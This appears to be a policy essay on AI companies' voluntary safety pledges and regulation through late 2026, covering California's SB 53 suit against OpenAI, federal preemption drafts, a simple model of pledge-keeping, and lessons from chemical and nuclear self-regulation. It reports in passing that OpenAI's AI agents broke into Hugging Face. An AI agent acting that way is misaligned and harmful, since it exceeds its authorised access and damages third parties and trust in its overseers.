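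The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication to the public instead, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson calculated that way. An order changing OpenAI's practices could matter more than either sum, because it might impose the kind of specific safety duties that SB 53 left out.

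The suit also gives OpenAI's voluntary promises some legal weight, since Bonta calls its safety assurances deceptive. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Mandatory disclosure is the natural remedy, because companies that must publish a framework and report incidents can't protect themselves by staying silent.

### Federal attempts to override the states

These state laws may not last. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. The law firm Alston & Bird expected his administration to challenge them within months. However, a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so only a court or Congress can override one.

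In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were offering a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

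The Senate draft might be strong enough to meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state laws. The House draft looks weaker, because it would replace one set of disclosure duties with another and stop states from going further. Its sponsors had not introduced it by December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the House draft could conflict with new California bills on testing and controlling AI development.

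### Binding rules now, or later

California officials now think SB 53 is too weak. In September Newsom signed two laws on the independence and qualifications of AI auditors, although the state has until 2029 to set up its register of them. According to Xinhua, the laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. In November the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended going much further, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under its recommendations, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and be able to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal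 Standard* (2025) had made a similar case a year earlier, arguing that companies should have a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and that agencies should have the power to turn good industry practice into minimum standards.

Opponents of SB 53 mostly argue that it is too early. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Reason worried that companies would file quarterly summaries even when nothing had changed, and that the reports would become a formality unless officials analysed them. Ziosi and colleagues note that a premature rule can lock in an ineffective policy, while a late one leaves people exposed. They argue that SB 53 addresses both risks by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write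 better rules.

That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but only if the state receives the evidence. The act did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, so it is failing to do what its defenders say it is for. Even someone who thinks the science is too immature for compulsory safety standards should want a much lower threshold for reporting incidents, because a developer doesn't need settled science to tell the state that its agents have broken into another company.

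Standards set by the state are harder to justify today, because regulators would have to choose tests that researchers still dispute and that developers could train their models to pass. An emergency shutdown power is easier to defend, because officials could use it after an attack had begun, without having predicted the danger from a benchmark. They would still need engineers who could tell an emergency from an ordinary fault, and companies would need a quick way to challenge a shutdown before a judge.

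## What separates the promises that were kept from those that were not

AI companies have clearly and provably broken few of their promises. More often, they kept part of a promise, rewrote it, or left outsiders unable to tell what they had done. The table covers the main cases up to early December 2026, with California's SB 53 at the end for comparison.

| Promise | How exact | What it covered | Who could check | What a breach would bring | Outcome |
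|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's list of uses it would refuse, 2018 | Fairly exact on weapons, vague on surveillance | Google's AI work | Staff, in part | Protests | Probably affected one bid; deleted in 2025 |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing, 2018 | Clear action, vague trigger | A rival close to AGI | Nobody named | Nothing formal | No sign that anyone invoked it |
| White House 2023: join a forum | Exact | All signers | Anyone | Criticism | Kept by all 16 |
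| White House 2023: test for listed dangers | Dangers listed, no standard for the tests | Only models above a moving threshold | Mainly the company | Criticism | Two of 16 documented tests for every danger |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power, 2023 | A number, but no clear period | One research team | Only OpenAI | Nothing formal | Reportedly far short |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Very exact | Its own models | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism | Withdrawn in 2026, before any test of it |
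| Access for the British institute, 2023 | Vague | Leading developers' new models | The institute | Questions from MPs | Poor at first, much better by 2026 |
| Seoul safety frameworks, 2024 | Exact deadline, thresholds left to companies | 20 signers | Anyone, for publication | Bad grades | 12 published by December 2025 |
| xAI's revised framework, 2025 | Exact deadline | xAI's models | Anyone | Criticism | Three months late |
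| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Fairly exact | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | Evaluators can tell the public | In place at Anthropic; narrower than promised at OpenAI |
| White House accord, 2026 | Vague, with deadlines added later | Six signers | Auditors, in private | Nothing formal | Too early to tell |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Mostly vague | Signers' models | Nobody named | Nothing formal | Too early to tell |
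| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Exact duties, but companies write the frameworks | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | At least two complaints, no penalty announced |

None of the pledges carried a formal penalty, so these cases can't show how much penalties help. The best evidence on that comes from other industries.

### The White House texts of 2023 and 2026

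Wang and colleagues published their three recommendations in August 2025, thirteen months before the White House accord, so its drafters could have used them.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies, later 16 | Six companies |
| Contents | Eight commitments, from testing to research on climate change | Four points on internal controls and oversight |
| Outsiders' role | Help attack new models to find dangers | Assess whether a company's controls work |
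| Oversight inside the company | "Trust and safety" teams | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model | No duty to publish the assessors' findings |
| Timing | Until regulation on the same issues | Deadlines agreed in December |

The accord meets none of the three recommendations in full. Wang and colleagues wanted each commitment to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. There have been deadlines since December, and a company can prove that it has a board committee, but nobody has said what evidence would prove that its controls are "robust."

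They also wanted commitments to suit the companies that make them. The accord does this a little better than the 2023 text, because most of its signers build frontier models, while the earlier signers included Adobe and Salesforce. But the chipmaker Nvidia signed the same four points as OpenAI.

The accord is weakest on public verification, where it is arguably worse than the eight commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues note that only one of those commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and the accord has no equivalent. If its signers followed the suggestion to report publicly after six months, their reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

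Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on who may audit under the accord, partly so that careful auditors don't lose work to careless ones. The commentary comes from the auditing business, which would gain from such rules, but the worry is sound because a company that can choose any auditor has little reason to pay more for a stricter one.

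The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 is even harder to check because officials kept it private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asking President Trump to release the framework. The need to keep some details of a test for weapons secret does not justify hiding what companies have agreed to do.

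### Four possible explanations

The precision of a promise seems mainly to determine whether outsiders can tell that it has failed. Every 2023 signer joined a forum for sharing safety information, perhaps because the promise was precise enough that the companies knew exactly what to do and anyone could see whether they had done it. But Anthropic's promise to pause was the most precise of all, down to the intervals between tests, and Anthropic withdrew it. OpenAI's promise to stop competing is so loosely worded that outsiders may never be able to prove a breach.

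The resources a promise requires explain more of the difference, but not all of it. Joining a forum takes a fee and some staff time, whereas giving safety researchers 20% of its computing power would have taken chips that OpenAI wanted for products. But writing a safety framework also takes little effort for a large company, and eight of the twenty Seoul signers had not published one that METR would count. xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. The 2023 promises were not simply too hard either, since Wang and colleagues gave at least one company full marks on six of the eight.

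The contrast between OpenAI's promise of computing power and Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is consistent with the idea that companies keep promises outsiders can check. Only OpenAI could measure how many chips its team received. METR could have told the public the same day if Anthropic had turned it away, and Anthropic had the evaluators at work within about five weeks of its promise. The Seoul deadline doesn't fit this pattern, because METR and The Midas Project both published lists of the companies that had missed it, and Mistral still had no framework ten months later. Exposure changes little if customers, staff and governments don't react.

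Mistral's conduct does fit the last explanation, pressure from law. It signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which is backed by legal duties, while its Seoul promise remained unmet. Anthropic's conduct fits poorly, because it dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 doesn't require a pause, though. The prospect of law may protect only the parts of a pledge that legislators are likely to enact, but this is a guess from very few cases.

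A dozen cases are too few to cleanly separate four explanations, particularly since the promises that demanded little of a company were often also easy to check. But how much a promise demanded and how easily others could tell if it was broken together explain the outcomes better than either does alone.

### A simple model

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *C* be what a company gains by breaking a pledge, *p* the chance that outsiders find out, and *L* what the company loses if they do. A company that cares only about money keeps the pledge when

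*C* < *p* × *L*

In this example, a company has pledged a month of outside testing before each launch. The testing would cost it $40 million in delayed sales, and being caught skipping it would cost $150 million in lost customers and recruits. If only the company's own staff know whether the tests took place, the chance of being caught might be 20%. The expected loss from skipping them is then $30 million, less than the $40 million saved, so the company skips them. An on-site evaluator might raise the chance to 80% and the expected loss to $120 million, so the company would run the tests.

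A rival turns the choice into a prisoner's dilemma. If whichever company launches a month ahead takes $100 million of business from the other, skipping leaves a company $140 million better off whatever its rival does, so even a company with evaluators on site will skip.

A common body could change this by fining any member that it caught another $100 million:

| Situation | Gain from skipping | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Result |
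|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider can see | $40 million | 20% | $150 million | $30 million | Skips |
| Evaluator on site | $40 million | 80% | $150 million | $120 million | Tests |
| Evaluator, and a rival | $140 million | 80% | $150 million | $120 million | Skips |
| Evaluator, a rival, and a fine | $140 million | 80% | $250 million | $200 million | Tests |
| A rival and a fine, but no evaluator | $140 million | 20% | $250 million | $50 million | Skips |

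With the evaluator and the fine, both companies test, neither gets a head start, and each gives up only the original $40 million. Without the evaluator, the fine would have to exceed $550 million to have the same effect. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference. Europe's maximum, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, would be enough even if the chance of exposure were only 10%.

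The company's third choice is to announce that it is dropping the pledge. If the bad publicity costs $20 million, that is cheaper than either testing or being caught. Closer checking could therefore lead companies to withdraw their promises instead of keeping them, and both Google and Anthropic withdrew theirs openly. A statute or compulsory membership of a body like FINRA removes this choice.

The model treats *L* crudely. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failures of self-regulation often hurt the whole industry. If one developer's accident costs AI companies $600 million in lost trust but only $150 million of that falls on the developer responsible, it will weigh only the $150 million. Lawsuits increase the responsible developer's own losses. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging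 Face break-in, so careless testing has become more expensive without any new rule. The model also leaves out conviction. Some people keep promises because they think they should, and a company that employs enough of them may keep its promises even when breaking them would be more profitable.

### Responsible Care

Writers on self-regulation often cite the chemical industry, where researchers could measure results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

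Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed itself every year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." No outsider had to verify the results, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

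King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether this worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so it included years before the programme and companies that never joined it. They then worked in three steps:

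1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A pound of a chemical that companies must report after a one-pound spill counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit.
2. They estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and measured how far each factory was above or below that figure.
3. They combined the factories into company scores and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

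Members of the programme started out polluting more than similar companies and improved no faster than non-members. In some versions of the analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not visibly reduce its members' emissions. Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress even if the programme contributed nothing to it.

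The study measured emissions, not accidents or worker safety, and its models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. If members had reported their early emissions more honestly than other companies, they would have looked dirtier relative to those companies than they really were.

King and Lenox suspect opportunism, because membership can work as a "smoke screen" that makes poor performers look like good ones. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. AI companies could use the White House accord in the same way. A developer sued over harm done by its model could cite the accord in its defence if it had a board committee and a friendly auditor's report.

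The chemical industry had tightened the programme by 2002, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives the research some credit for the reforms and concludes that effective programmes usually have outside pressure behind them, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. If King is right about the research, measurement by outsiders helped bring about reforms that ten years of self-assessment had not, but it took more than a decade and a law that forced companies to publish the data.

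### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other companies' plants, to inspect its members. King and Lenox draw on work by Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

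INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO has twice passed its assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In terms of the model, INPO raised the chance of exposure because the peers understood the plant, and the NRC raised the loss because it could close the plant.

The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care because every US operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC's inspections, or experience, may have produced much of the improvement. Still, both cases suggest that an industry body had more effect when somebody outside the industry could punish the companies it criticised.

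AI, like nuclear power, has only a handful of leading companies. The AI companies also share a reputation, as chemical companies did. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes across several US industries, found that they arose in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

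The comparison with nuclear power is much weaker in other respects. Regulation limited competition among nuclear operators, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs had less reason to fear losing customers. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, some to a foreign developer. No US agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses every US reactor. AI models also change faster than reactors, so an inspector's experience with one model may not apply to its successor.

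Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for the AI industry today, because developers have no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory. A count of incidents would be a start, but California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its incidents. Even complete reports would reveal little about the worst risks. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their measure because they were too rare to show how well a company was doing, and an AI catastrophe would be rarer still.

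### Drafts of law

Defenders of pledges often see them as an early version of regulation, in which companies try out a practice and legislators adopt what works. The September 2023 text of the White House commitments describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime." OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, likewise counts the voluntary commitments among the "building blocks" that already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the proposal would also write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

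The history of safety frameworks supports this view. METR proposed them in 2023, and California passed a law requiring them two years later. The view would be less convincing if legislators regularly adopted the easy parts of a pledge and left out the hard ones. They have already done so once with the Seoul commitments, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes the promise to hold back a dangerous model. If a federal law also left that promise out, pledges would look like drafts of rather weak laws.

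### A way to delay law

Sceptics think companies make promises to avoid regulation. Metzinger made this charge against the ethics guidelines of the 2010s, and others have made it against Responsible Care. Nick Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the argument that the programme began as a defensive move to "head off an avalanche of regulation," though he thinks its later auditing was remarkable. The worry is reasonable for the AI accord because President Trump opposes a federal AI law, and the accord lets his administration show that it has acted without one.

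The motive is easier to establish than the effect. After Bhopal, Congress passed an important law creating the Toxic Release Inventory in 1986, three years before Responsible Care began. In December 2026, two months after the accord, Congress had three bills before it that would let the government block dangerous models. If one of them passes soon, it will be hard to argue that the accord delayed legislation much. The sceptics would have good evidence if legislators dropped a bill and gave the accord as their reason, or if lobbyists presented it in their messages as a substitute for law.

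Companies also have more direct ways to influence lawmakers. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump. If Congress does nothing, such donations may explain it better than the one-page accord does.

Accidents may affect the timing of laws more than pledges do. Bhopal preceded both the inventory and Responsible Care, and the Hugging Face break-in preceded the accord. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws call the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot to us all." A pledge and a law that follow the same accident may have little influence on each other.

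### The only arrangement fast enough

Supporters of self-regulation also argue that legislation can't keep up with AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and developers don't have to comply until January 2027. By contrast, four companies set up the Frontier Model Forum within five days of promising to create or join such a forum.

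Companies often make promises much faster than they keep them. Most of the missing Seoul frameworks were almost ten months overdue when METR counted them in December 2025, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had not announced a launch a year later. If the authority still cannot test anything by the end of 2027, the argument that industry bodies can act faster than legislators will be much weaker. It would be stronger if an industry body found a new danger and got every leading developer to act on it within weeks, while legislators were still drafting a law.

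Governments can also act quickly. No industry body has yet acted as quickly as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to take two new models offline. But Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, and acting quickly is not much use unless the people involved can judge the danger correctly. A law could give an agency the power to act in advance and leave the tests to specialists who can revise them every few months, which is roughly how the NRC and INPO divided the work.
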